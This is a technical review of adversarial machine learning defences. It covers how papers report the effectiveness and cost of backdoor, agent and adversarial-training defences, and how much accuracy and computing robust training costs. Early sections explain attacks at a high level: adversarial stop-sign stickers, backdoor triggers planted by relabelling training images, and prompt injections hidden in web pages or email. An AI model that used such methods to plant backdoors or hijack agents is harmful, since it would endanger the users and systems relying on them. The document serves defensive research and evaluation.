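# How the cost and effectiveness of machine learning defences are reported, and how gaps in reporting affect their use

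## What does a machine learning security mitigation do, and how is it measured?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine learning systems and of ways to withstand them. A machine learning model gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers (parameters, or weights) until its answers fit a large set of training data. The trained model then processes new inputs. An attacker can interfere at either stage. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes attacks at both stages on the email spam filters of the 2000s.

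A mitigation, or defence, is any change to the data, the training, the model or the surrounding system that aims to make an attack fail or require more effort or resources from the attacker. Defences also have drawbacks for the system they protect. The model may make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, run more slowly, need more computing to train, or reject legitimate requests. Cryptographers can often prove, under stated conditions, that a scheme is secure. As Vassilev and colleagues point out, no comparable proofs exist for widely used learning algorithms, and people adopt most defences because they appear to work in practice. The case for a defence therefore depends heavily on measuring how well it stops attacks and how large its drawbacks are.

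### Evasion and poisoning

In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and alters an input at the time of use, producing an adversarial example. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, demonstrated this on a stop sign. They trained an image classifier, a model that gives each picture one label from a fixed list, to recognise road signs. They then searched by computer for a pattern of black and white patches that would make the classifier label a stop sign "Speed Limit 45". The pattern had to work from a passing car, so the search used photographs taken at many distances and angles. It also confined the changes to the surface of the sign and penalised colours that a printer could not reproduce. The researchers printed the patches and stuck them on a real sign, where they looked like graffiti. In video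 from a moving car, the classifier labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45" in 84.8% of frames.

Most research on evasion uses a more precise version of the same idea. For an input *x* with correct label *y*, a model *f*, and a measure *D* of the distance between two inputs, an adversarial example is an input *x′* such that *D*(*x*, *x′*) ≤ ε and *f*(*x′*) ≠ *y*, where ε is the limit on the attacker's changes. For images, *D* is often the largest change to any single pixel. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) concedes that this definition is highly limited as a description of real threats, but defends it because it is precise enough to test and because a model that fails under small pixel changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks.

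In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Some poisoning lowers performance on every input, which the model's owner will probably notice, and some changes the answer for a few chosen inputs. A backdoor is hidden behaviour, planted during training, that appears only when an input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted backdoors in a road-sign model, using triggers such as a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign. They added the trigger to some of the training pictures and changed the labels on those pictures to the answer an attacker would want, so the network learned to associate the trigger with the false label. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than 1%. A customer who had paid an outside firm to train the model, and who checked it on held-back pictures, would have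 found nothing wrong, because none of those pictures contained the trigger. Gu and colleagues also stress that an attacker who controls training can use almost any object as the trigger, including an inconspicuous one, whereas the sticker attack on a normally trained model needs a carefully computed pattern.

Language models face attacks similar to both of these. In a jailbreak, a user words a request to get around the restrictions that a developer placed on the model's output. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in a web page or email that the model will later read. Indirect prompt injection is especially serious for agents, which are systems that let a model act through tools such as a browser or a mail account. Vassilev and colleagues categorise jailbreaks and prompt injections separately from evasion, but all of them work through the inputs of a trained model.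 Poisoning applies to language models more directly, because developers collect much of their training text from websites that outsiders can edit or buy.

### Where a defence can act

Cleaning the training data is the earliest chance to stop poisoning. One of the first methods tests each example in turn and discards it if adding it makes the trained model less accurate. Other methods look for outliers, assuming that poisoned examples differ from genuine ones. These checks take computing time and can discard rare but genuine examples along with the poisoned ones.

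A defender can also change the training itself. Adversarial training, a leading defence against evasion, repeatedly generates adversarial examples during training and trains the model on them with their correct labels. The resulting model is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs, and generating the examples adds a lot of computation to training. Against poisoning, a defender can split the data into separate portions, train a model on each and combine their predictions by vote. A few poisoned examples then affect only a few of the models, but the defender has to train and run all of them.

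Repair is for people who already have a finished model, perhaps one they downloaded, and suspect it has a backdoor. Some tools try to reconstruct the trigger by searching for a pattern that reliably changes the model's answers. The defender then prunes the network (deletes parts of it) or fine-tunes it (trains it a little further). Either step can damage the model's ordinary abilities as well as the backdoor.

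Filters inspect a model's inputs or outputs without changing the model itself. A chatbot's filter may be a second language model that classifies each request or reply as harmful or harmless. It adds delay and sometimes blocks legitimate users. Other defences alter the input before it reaches the model. One sends the model several randomly altered copies of the same prompt and combines the answers, which multiplies the number of model calls and may make the answers worse.

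Some protections are ordinary system controls that use no machine learning. Publishers of large image collections often distribute a list of web addresses instead of the images themselves, so an attacker who buys an expired domain can replace the images it hosted. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) proposes that publishers provide a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of each file, and that downloaders reject any file whose fingerprint no longer matches. This blocks the swap completely, but it also rejects files that changed for harmless reasons. A looser fingerprint that tolerates small edits would keep many of those files, but an attacker could craft poisoned images to match it.

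*AI Data Security* recommends digitally signing trusted revisions of a dataset and recording where the data came from. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued this guidance jointly with the National Security Agency, the FBI and international partners. For agents, the equivalent control is to limit permissions. Removing an agent's access to outgoing mail prevents it from leaking documents by email, but also from sending the user's legitimate messages.

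### The attacker in the test

A defence that stops a vandal with stickers may not stop an engineer who has a copy of the model. Evaluations therefore need a threat model, which is a set of stated assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, and about the defender's resources. *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey paper) by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) set out an early threat model that covered the whole path from collecting data to acting on a model's output.

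Carlini and colleagues describe an attacker by its goals, knowledge and capabilities. In the stop sign case, the attacker's goal was to make the model answer "Speed Limit 45", which is harder than causing any mistake at all. The attacker had access to the sign but not to the vehicle. It also matters whether the defender can retrain the model, see its weights, or obtain data known to be clean. A firm that rents a model over the internet may be unable to do any of these.

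Attacks are described by how much the attacker knows about the model. An attacker with white-box access knows the model completely, including its parameters. An attacker with black-box access cannot see inside the model and can at most send inputs and observe the outputs. Gray-box access covers the wide range of partial knowledge between the two. Eykholt and colleagues assumed white-box access for their sticker attack, partly because an attacker could reverse engineer a close approximation of a car's model.

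An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Many standard attacks on image classifiers use the gradient, which measures how small changes to each pixel would affect the model's error. Some defences scramble the gradient, so these attacks fail and the defence looks strong, even though the model is no harder to fool. An attacker who knows this can estimate the gradient from the model's outputs, or build an adversarial example on a similar model and use it against the defended one. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without adaptive attacks to be of very limited use. Following a long-standing principle in cryptography, they hold that a defence should withstand an attacker who knows everything about how it works except a replaceable secret, such as a key or freshly drawn random numbers. Published studies vary considerably in how far they follow this advice.

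### The basic measurements

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, unattacked inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a stated attack. Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure, because a better attack might succeed where the tested ones failed. When a tester tries several attacks, the stricter method is to count an input as correct only if the model gets it right under all of them.

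Attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. In the stop sign experiment, it was 84.8% of video frames. For backdoors, *SoK*, a survey of backdoor defences (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), defines it as the number of times the backdoor activates divided by the number of inputs that contain the trigger. Robust accuracy can fall without attack success rate rising. If a model mistakes an altered stop sign for a yield sign, the wrong answer lowers robust accuracy, but an attacker who wanted "Speed Limit 45" has failed.

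The false positive rate of a filter or detector is the share of legitimate inputs that it wrongly flags. Most detectors produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which an input counts as suspicious. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more legitimate inputs, so a single false positive rate describes only one threshold. For defences that refuse some inputs, Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting results across the range of thresholds.

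Overhead is the extra time, computing, memory, energy or money that a defended system needs compared with the baseline, which is the same system without the defence. Abad and colleagues recommend timing both systems on identical hardware. Training overhead occurs once for each model, but any overhead at the time of use recurs with every input.

### An invented example

Suppose a road-sign classifier is tested on 1,000 ordinary photographs, of which 50 show stop signs and none shows a "Speed Limit 45" sign. It is then tested on copies of the same photographs, which an attacker has altered to try to make it answer "Speed Limit 45" every time. The table gives results for the undefended model and for three defences. One combines adversarial training with an input filter. Another is a repair that pruned so much of the network that the model now calls everything a stop sign. The third is a filter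 that refuses every photograph. A refused photograph counts as not classified correctly. All the figures are invented.

| Invented figures | No defence (baseline) | Adversarial training and filter | Over-pruned model | Filter that refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95% | 91% | 5% | 0% |
| Robust accuracy | 10% | 50% | 5% | 0% |
| Attack success rate | 85% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
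| False positive rate | no filter | 3% | no filter | 100% |
| Time per photograph | 10 ms | 14 ms | 10 ms | 1 ms |
| Total training time | 20 hours | 120 hours | 21 hours | 20 hours |

Adversarial training with a filter cuts the attack success rate from 85% to 15%. Clean accuracy drops by four percentage points, as the number of ordinary photographs the system fails on rises from 50 to 90. Of those 90 failures, 30 are refusals by the filter. Each photograph takes 40% longer to process, and training takes six times as long.

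The two useless systems score best if attack success is the only measure. The over-pruned model gives the same answer to every input, and that answer is not "Speed Limit 45". The filter that refuses everything gives the attacker no answer at all. Other measures can be just as misleading on their own; for example, the fastest system in the table does no work. An evaluation that reports a fall in attack success but omits clean accuracy and refusals does not rule out either failure.

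Even accurately reported figures depend on how the evaluator counts refusals. Suppose the working defence refuses 250 of the attacked photographs. An evaluator who counts those refusals as safe outcomes can report 75% instead of the 50% in the table. Clean accuracy becomes 94% if it is calculated only on the 970 ordinary photographs that the filter let through. Counting a refusal as safe is reasonable if a human driver can take over, but much less so if there is no driver.

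The working defence is better than no defence on some rows and worse on others. Vassilev and colleagues recommend measuring such properties together and plotting the results to compare defences. One defence is clearly preferable to another if it is better on at least one property and worse on none. Otherwise, the choice depends on the setting. Carlini and colleagues accept that any loss of clean accuracy may be too much where attacks are very unlikely and a mistake under attack would do little harm.

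## What do papers on defences report, and what do they leave out?

A reader can draw up a table like the one above for a real defence only if its inventors published the figures. Several research teams have each read a set of papers one by one and recorded which measurements each paper included. The teams covered backdoor defences, protections for language-model agents, and security tools that use one particular type of neural network. In all three areas, fewer papers reported running costs than effectiveness.

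### Backdoor defences

Abad and colleagues collected 183 papers on backdoor defences. They took 133 from five leading AI conferences and 48 from four leading security conferences, covering the years 2018 to 2025. They added two papers from elsewhere, on the defences Fine-Pruning and STRIP, because other researchers often use these for comparison. For each paper, they recorded by hand which metrics, datasets and attacks it used, whether it tested an adaptive attacker, and what the defender had to know or possess.

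The table gives their main counts. The whole-sample figures in the first two rows are averages of the figures for the two venue types, weighted by the number of papers in each.

| Reported in the paper | AI venues | Security venues | Whole sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | about 65% | about 80% | about 69% |
| Clean accuracy | about 48% | about 39% | about 46% |
| Test against an adaptive attacker | about 55% | about 67% | about 58% |
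| Execution time | no separate figure | no separate figure | about 5% |
| How stealthy the tested attacks were | no separate figure | no separate figure | 9 of 183 papers |

Fewer than half of the papers report clean accuracy, and only about nine in the sample report how long the defence takes to run. Many also leave out the attack success rate without the defence, so readers cannot tell how much of a low rate with the defence is due to the defence and how much to a weak attack.

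The audit also checked whether papers discuss what a defence does to a model that has no backdoor. This matters because someone who downloads a model seldom knows whether it has a backdoor, and may try to repair a clean model. Abad and colleagues found that most papers do not discuss this, though more of the recent ones do, sometimes only vaguely. They chart the results by year and give no overall percentage.

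A smaller audit in *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) covered the test procedures of six backdoor-defence papers. None of the procedures included training a matched twin, a clean model with the same training recipe, schedule and random seed as the poisoned model. Xu and colleagues credit the papers on two defences with reporting how much accuracy a model without a backdoor loses.

The percentages for clean accuracy need careful reading because they count every paper, including those on defences that the metric does not suit. A detector that classifies a finished model as clean or backdoored does not change the model, so it has no loss of clean accuracy to report. Its drawback for ordinary users is false positives. Xu and colleagues write that, for every defence they survey that edits a model's weights, a loss of clean accuracy is reported alongside the fall in attack success. If that holds more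 widely, most of the papers without clean accuracy describe detectors or other methods that do not edit the model. Inconsistent naming also makes the counting harder, and some authors use unusual metrics of their own, such as an "anomaly index".

Execution time is different, because every defence takes time to run. A slow check may be acceptable if it runs once before a model's release, but the reader still needs to know whether it takes minutes or days. When Abad and colleagues ran a selection of defences themselves, three did not finish within ten hours. Anyone can also run a defence on a clean model, so any paper could report a test without an attack. Leaving out execution time or tests without an attack is therefore better evidence of a gap in reporting than leaving out clean accuracy.

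Reported costs often come from tests on easy problems. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, which has small colour pictures in ten classes. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. A defence that takes a few minutes on handwritten digits may be impractical on ImageNet-1K.

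Two of the audit's summary statements go further than its detailed counts, which are safer to cite. The introduction says that researchers almost never test defences against adaptive attackers, but the results put the share at 58%. The conclusion says that 73% of defences use *only* MNIST or CIFAR-10, but the introduction gives that figure for defences that use either dataset, possibly alongside others.

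The audit's sample is also limited. It leaves out journals and several respected security conferences, and it stops partway through 2025. The security percentages are based on 48 papers, so one paper changes them by about two percentage points. The nine conferences are among the most selective in their fields, and stricter reviewing might make their papers more complete than others. If so, a wider sample would show less complete reporting, but the audit has no data on papers published elsewhere.

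### Defences for agents

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers on the security of language-model agents, 92 of which propose or evaluate at least one defence. It sorts these 92 into four groups by how they treat cost. Tokens, in the last row, are the short pieces of text that a language model processes, and the price of using a model is usually set per token.

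| Treatment of cost | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed only in words or in theory | 36 | 39% |
| Security and usefulness measured | 23 | 25% |
| Security and computing cost measured | 15 | 16% |
| Security, usefulness, tokens and delay all measured | 18 | 20% |

Adding the groups together, 41 papers (45%) measure how useful the agent remains and 33 (36%) measure some computing cost.

Not all of the group of 36 are failures to report. The group includes conceptual papers, for example on how to divide a system into compartments that do not trust one another, and a proposal that nobody has built has no running time. If all 36 were conceptual, the 18 papers with complete reporting would make up 32% of the remaining 56. The share of complete reports among papers that had something to measure is therefore between 20% and 32%.

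Even the lower figures for the share of papers that report computing cost are well above the 5% of backdoor papers that report execution time. Part of the difference is probably because companies that sell access to language models count tokens for billing, so researchers who test agents get one measure of cost without extra work. The two audits also use different criteria, since Shahriar and colleagues count papers that report either tokens or time.

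Papers on attacks against agents leave out similar information. Of the 86 papers on threats in the survey, 66 report an attack success rate or an equivalent score as their main result. Only 19 of those 66 also report how useful the agent remained under the same attack, and only 14 report how many tokens or how much time the attack used.

A paper can also report usefulness in a way that hides a loss of it. Several papers on defences against prompt injection report a win rate, which compares the quality of the defended model's answers with that of a reference model's answers to the same prompts. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) argues that a high win rate does not show that the answers are good, because the measure is purely relative. The paper recommends also scoring the defended and undefended models against known correct answers across a range of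 tasks. An audit that checks only whether a paper measured usefulness would give full credit for a win rate.

### Defences that use generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks trained against each other. One produces synthetic data, and the other learns to distinguish it from real data. Security researchers use GANs, for instance, to create extra examples of rare attacks or to model normal network traffic so that they can detect anything unusual.

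Ndayipfukamiye, Ding and colleagues (2025) reviewed this work in *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* and have since extended the review to June 2026. It covers 289 publications, graded by the most demanding test each defence had undergone. For 146 of them, just over half, this was an offline trial. Of these, 131 used a single dataset and 15 had stronger controls, such as repeated runs or more datasets. Another 108 tested the defence on something outside its ordinary training data, such as a later period or an unfamiliar type of attack. The remaining 35 used a realistic testbed or a distributed system, or measured resource costs. None showed sustained use in a working organisation, though companies may run such systems without publishing about them.

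Of the 289 publications, 231 contain an original experiment. Of those 231, 202 report accuracy, 130 report the hardware used, 64 report the false positive rate and 22 report running time. Hardware is therefore reported about six times as often as running time.

The low figure for false positives is surprising, because 161 of the experiments concern detection, where false alarms are a central cost. At least 97 of those 161 must lack the figure. Readers can sometimes work it out, however. Many of the studies report recall (the share of attacks that the detector catches) and precision (the share of its alarms that are real attacks). If *r* is recall, *p* is precision and *q* is the share of attacks in the test data, then:

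false positive rate = *r* × (1 − *p*)/*p* × *q*/(1 − *q*)

Readers can't work out a detector's false positive rate from its precision and recall unless they also know what share of the test data consists of attacks. A detector with 90% recall and 90% precision has a false positive rate of 10% if half of the test data consists of attacks, but about 1.1% if only a tenth does. Of the 231 studies, 164 describe their sample or its balance of classes.

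This review is only indirect evidence about defences for machine learning models, because in 200 of the 289 publications the GAN helps to detect threats such as network intrusions. Only 21 mainly aim to make a model harder to fool, and only two mainly address poisoning. Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues could not obtain 410 of the 718 reports they sought from databases, and those reports may not resemble the rest. A second reviewer independently reassessed 62 of the 308 database reports that they had read in full, and agreed with the first reviewer on 60. This check covered which papers to include, but not the later counts of what each paper reported.

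### Defences against adversarial examples

No comparable count appears to exist for defences against adversarial examples, one of the oldest and largest parts of the field. The closest substitute is a general judgement in *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust image classifiers with ordinary ones. It states that almost everyone who proposes a robust model reports its clean and robust accuracy, but few calculate the gap between it and an undefended model. The paper does not say how many publications this judgement is based on.

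If the judgement is right, the typical omission here is the baseline. In the invented example above, a paper that left it out would give the defended classifier's clean accuracy but not the undefended one's, so the reader could not work out how much the defence lowered it.

Researchers in this area have focused on counting how many defences fail when properly attacked. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) re-examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on scrambled gradients, and adaptive attacks got past all seven. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a later re-evaluation of thirteen defences from 2018 to 2020, all of which could be broken in a similar way. These counts show how often claims of robustness were wrong, but not how many papers reported the cost of their defence.

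A proper audit of how defence papers report costs could start from papers that have already been collected. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a test of whether AI systems can break published defences without human help, began with a large automated search of the literature. A language model narrowed the results to 1,652 papers that might describe defences against adversarial examples. The researchers then picked out by hand 211 papers that had public code and differed from one another, and their final collection has 51 implementations from 46 papers. The 1,652 papers would be a better starting point for the audit than the smaller sets, because researchers who publish their code may also be more careful about reporting in general.

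### Costs that nobody measured and costs that are hard to find

If an audit has an empty cell for a defence's cost, the researchers who proposed the defence may not have measured the cost, may have measured it and left it out, or may have put it in an appendix or code repository where the auditor missed it. Abad and colleagues recorded the metrics that researchers reported in their experiments, but their percentages do not separate these cases, or distinguish a missing figure from one that would make no sense for the defence. Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues used separate codes for "not reported" and "not applicable", but applied the second only to publications without an experiment.

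Abad and colleagues found few papers that report execution time, and overlooked appendices are unlikely to explain why. Even if they had missed two such papers for every one they found, the true share would still be only about 15%. They are more likely to have missed reports of clean accuracy, because papers use several names for it.

Someone choosing a defence can find a figure in an appendix within a few minutes, but if nobody measured it, they have to obtain the defence and run it themselves. About 80% of the backdoor-defence papers provide source code, so a reader with suitable hardware can often time the defence directly. This is much harder for the GAN studies, because only 17 of the 231 experiments came with any public code, data or model from the authors.

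### Why the omissions persist

Abad and colleagues say that pressure to publish quickly and a lack of clear guidelines for evaluation lead researchers to choose baselines that are simple to run. They also point to the computing time that thorough testing needs, which was more than 170 days for their own comparison of 15 defences. That is a good explanation for why researchers test few attacks or use small datasets, but not for why they leave out the running time of their own defence, which anyone running an experiment can record with almost no effort.

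A better explanation for missing times is that they depend on the hardware. Shahriar and colleagues warn that measurements of resource use from different tasks, workloads and machines cannot be ranked against one another, and an author might reasonably conclude that a figure in seconds would mislead. Dividing the defended system's time by the undefended system's time on the same machine removes much of the problem, though the ratio can still change with model size or processor type. Comparing a defence with its rivals takes more work. Backdoor papers typically compare a new method with five or six others, and if the earlier papers give no usable times, the author has to rerun them all.

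Shared software may also influence what researchers measure. BackdoorBench is a widely used toolkit and public ranking for backdoor defences. According to Xu and colleagues, the ranking scores each defence on the attack success that remains and the clean accuracy lost, and does not penalise slow defences. The toolkit also will not run with a poisoning rate of zero. Xu and colleagues therefore had to approximate a clean model by poisoning ten images, or one image where ten were enough to plant the backdoor. They separately bypassed the restriction to check the result. Most papers do not test their defence on a model that has not been attacked, and researchers cannot run that test with the toolkit as supplied.

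Page limits are another possible cause, but none of the audits tested this. Lack of space is a weak reason to omit running time, which needs only one extra column in an existing table. A test on clean models requires additional experiments and space to report them.

Reviewers may also care more about stopping attacks than about side effects. This would fit the figures for backdoor papers. Those at security venues are more likely than those at AI venues to report attack success and to test an adaptive attacker, but less likely to report clean accuracy. But the same pattern would appear if security venues published more detectors. Telling the two explanations apart would require separate counts for detectors and repairs at each type of venue, or access to the reviews.

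## What does robust training cost in accuracy and computing?

Few papers on adversarial training calculate how much it reduces clean accuracy, but other researchers have since worked this out, along with much of the extra computing it requires. On average, adversarially trained image classifiers are 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images than undefended networks of similar design, depending on the task. A training step with the usual settings takes about nine times as much arithmetic as one in ordinary training.

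### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters, *θ*, to reduce its loss *L*, a number that measures how far the model's answers are from the correct labels. Adversarial training reduces the loss on the worst allowed version of each image instead. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the goal as a "min-max" objective:

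minimise over *θ*: the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ maximum over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) ]

Here *f* is the model with parameters *θ*, *x* is an image, *y* is its correct label, and *δ* is the attacker's change to the image. *S* is the set of changes the attacker may make. In the most common test on CIFAR-10, *S* contains every change that moves no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, a limit researchers write as 8/255. The inner part of the formula is a search for the most damaging change, and the outer part adjusts the model to withstand it.

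Finding the most damaging change exactly is impractical for a large network, so trainers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start with a small random change to the image.
2. Run the changed image through the network and compute the loss (a forward pass).
3. Work back through the network to find how each pixel affects the loss (a backward pass).
4. Move every pixel a small, fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss.
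5. Pull back any pixel that has gone past the limit. This is the "projection".

The trainer repeats steps 2 to 5 several times, then updates the model using the changed image and its correct label. Bartoldson and colleagues used ten rounds, moving a distance of 2/255 in each. Four rounds in one direction are enough to reach the limit of 8/255, and the other rounds let the search try different combinations of pixels.

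Each round needs a new forward and backward pass because the gradient changes when the image changes. The trainer also can't reuse finished adversarial examples, because the model keeps changing and old examples may no longer fool it.

Bartoldson and colleagues measured computation in units of one forward pass. An ordinary training step takes about three units, one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass. A backward pass within the search takes only one unit, because it computes gradients for the image and not for the model's weights. Each round of search has one forward and one backward pass, so ten rounds take 20 units.

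Their count includes another seven units because they used TRADES, a popular version of adversarial training from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019). TRADES adds the model's loss on the clean image to a penalty for giving a different output on the changed one. The trainer can weight the penalty to favour clean or robust accuracy. The seven units are one for a forward pass on the clean image before the search, two for the forward passes that compute the loss, and four for a backward pass over both images. The total is 27 units, nine times the three units ordinary training takes.

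Counted the same way, training without TRADES takes 2*k* + 3 units for a search of *k* rounds. This is 7.7 times as much computation as ordinary training for ten rounds and 1.7 times as much for one round, which is why so much research has gone into shortening the search.

### The loss of clean accuracy

RobustBench is a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers. It tests them with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and lists each model's clean and robust accuracy. In *VanillaBench*, published in July 2026, Niklas Bunzel compared all 186 robust models on four of its rankings with undefended ("vanilla") models. The formula for the gap is simple:

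gap = clean accuracy of the robust model − clean accuracy of the undefended model

A negative gap means that the robust model is less accurate than the undefended model. Choosing the undefended model is difficult. Bunzel used several, including the best on public accuracy leaderboards and a network with the same architecture (the arrangement of its layers) as the robust model, or a similar one. The table shows averages. In its second row, the limit applies to the combined size of all the pixel changes (the square root of the sum of their squares) instead of the largest single change. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

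| Test and limit on the attacker | Robust models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap to best undefended model | Gap to similar network | Gap, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, largest change 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −12.0 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, combined change 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −7.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, largest change 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −29.5 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
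| ImageNet, largest change 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −17.9 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

On the first test, the accuracy gap between undefended and robust models is 12.0 or 7.6 points, depending on the baseline. The best undefended model classifies 99.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, but it has a stronger architecture than most robust models, which tend to use an older family called WideResNet. Undefended WideResNets reach about 96%, so around 4.4 of the 12 points come from the choice of network. The 7.6-point gap is therefore closer to the effect of adversarial training itself, though someone free to use any model would lose all 12 points by choosing a robust one.

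With a loss of 7.6 points, a network that would otherwise make four mistakes in every 100 images makes nearly 12, about three times as many.

Bunzel matched 90 models to an undefended network with the same architecture and 94 to a related one; two had no match. For example, Bunzel found no published accuracy for an undefended WideResNet-70-16, one of the largest networks in common use, and used a smaller WideResNet instead. Restricting the comparison to exact matches shrinks the CIFAR-100 gap from 17.5 to 14.0 points but slightly widens both CIFAR-10 gaps. Some of these changes may come from comparing a different set of robust models, as only 10 of the 38 on CIFAR-100 have an exact match.

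Even when a robust model is matched exactly with an undefended one, only the architecture is the same. About a quarter of the robust models on the two largest-change CIFAR tests had extra training data. If their undefended counterparts did not, the accuracy gap understates how much accuracy is lost through adversarial training. The ImageNet gap is probably too small as well, because the baselines come from an older training recipe and a better one exists for many of the same networks.

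The tables in *VanillaBench* are more reliable than some of its captions. One caption says that no robust model exceeds 64% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the average in the table is 87.5%. The robust accuracies may be too high, because they come from AutoAttack alone and other attacks can be stronger. RobustBench also records the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved. For the CIFAR-100 model that Bunzel lists as the most robust, an attack adapted to the defence cut robust accuracy from 44.8% to 42.3%, which moved the model into second place.

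Averages also combine old and new models. On ImageNet, the mean clean accuracy of robust models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024. On CIFAR-10, the ten models that were most robust on the first test trail the best undefended model by an average of 5.9 points, about half the gap for the whole group. On CIFAR-100, the ten most robust models still trail by 21.2 points.

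### Adjusting the balance

Developers can choose how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) describes models trained on a mixture of clean images and attacks of several strengths. One WideResNet classified 94.2% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, 82.6% when attackers could change each pixel by up to 2/255, and 48.3% at 8/255. Giving clean images more weight in training raised clean accuracy to 94.6% and lowered accuracy at 8/255 to 46.6%. But in a smaller network, the same adjustment improved both figures, so the original settings had reduced clean accuracy without improving robustness at 8/255.

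*FrameShield* (2025) reports a similar loss of clean performance outside image classification, in a system that looks for unusual events in video. Switching to TRADES recovered a little of that performance but noticeably reduced robustness on every dataset.

The timing of adversarial training may matter for large general-purpose models. CLIP learns to match pictures with text and can then sort images into categories it never saw as labels. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) found that fine-tuning CLIP on adversarial images damaged this general ability. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) also found large drops in accuracy on clean images after brief adversarial fine-tuning, but reported that a version trained adversarially from the beginning could still handle new categories. That approach requires adversarial training throughout the stage of development that uses the most computing.

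### What extra computing buys

By 2023, the most robust models were often very large and came from industrial laboratories. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, asked how far this approach could go. They trained 320 models on CIFAR-10, which took more than ten thousand hours of graphics processor (GPU) time. The models differed in size, length of training and number of search rounds, and some had a million extra synthetic images. The researchers took the best robust accuracy at each level of computing and fitted a curve:

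robust accuracy = 50.86 × (computing)^0.01

Robust accuracy grew very slowly with computing, with an exponent of 0.01. A thousandfold increase in computing would multiply robust accuracy by 1000^0.01, or about 1.07, so a model at 60% would reach about 64%. Electricity costs grew almost in proportion to computing, with an exponent of 0.95, so the same increase would multiply the electricity bill by about 700.

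These experiments covered only a hundredfold range of computing, so the thousandfold figure is an extrapolation. Debenedetti and colleagues also failed to reproduce a leading result, getting 59.9% robust accuracy from a published recipe whose inventors had reported 63.6%. That shortfall is nearly as large as the predicted gain from a thousand times more computing.

Bartoldson and colleagues obtained much better results a year later by varying the size of the network and the amount and quality of the synthetic training images. Their best model, trained on 500 million images, reached 73.7% robust accuracy and 93.7% clean accuracy. On the 2023 curve, raising robust accuracy to that level from Debenedetti and colleagues' best result of 60.1% would have taken roughly 700 million times as much computing, far more than Bartoldson and colleagues used. The 0.01 exponent therefore applies to the recipes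 that Debenedetti and colleagues tested, and better recipes can achieve much more with the same amount of computing. Bartoldson and colleagues also found that the previous record-holding model was too large and was trained on too little data. A network less than a third of its size, trained with the same amount of computing, was about one percentage point more robust.

Their own forecast was still pessimistic. With the best possible synthetic images, their formula for the loss is:

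*L* = *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β* + *E*

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the experiments. Larger networks and more data shrink the first two terms but not *E*. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and that approaching this level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end GPUs.

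More recent work has reduced the training computation again. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) add random noise to each image and then smooth the image with a filter that preserves edges, during both training and use. Together with adversarial training, this gave 74.3% robust accuracy with about 35% of the training computation of Bartoldson and colleagues' best model. Clean accuracy was 90.1%, 3.6 points lower than that model's. Stalder and colleagues attribute most of this drop to small differences in training and to using less synthetic data.

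Random noise can scramble the gradient, so a defence that uses it can look stronger than it is when tested with a standard attack. When Stalder and colleagues used an attack that averages over the noise, robust accuracy fell to 73.0%. They concede that the filter may also hide gradients, though they still measured some improvement with an attack designed to get around this. The defence does seem to save computing, but whether it is more robust than the 2024 model depends on the attack used.

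### Faster training methods

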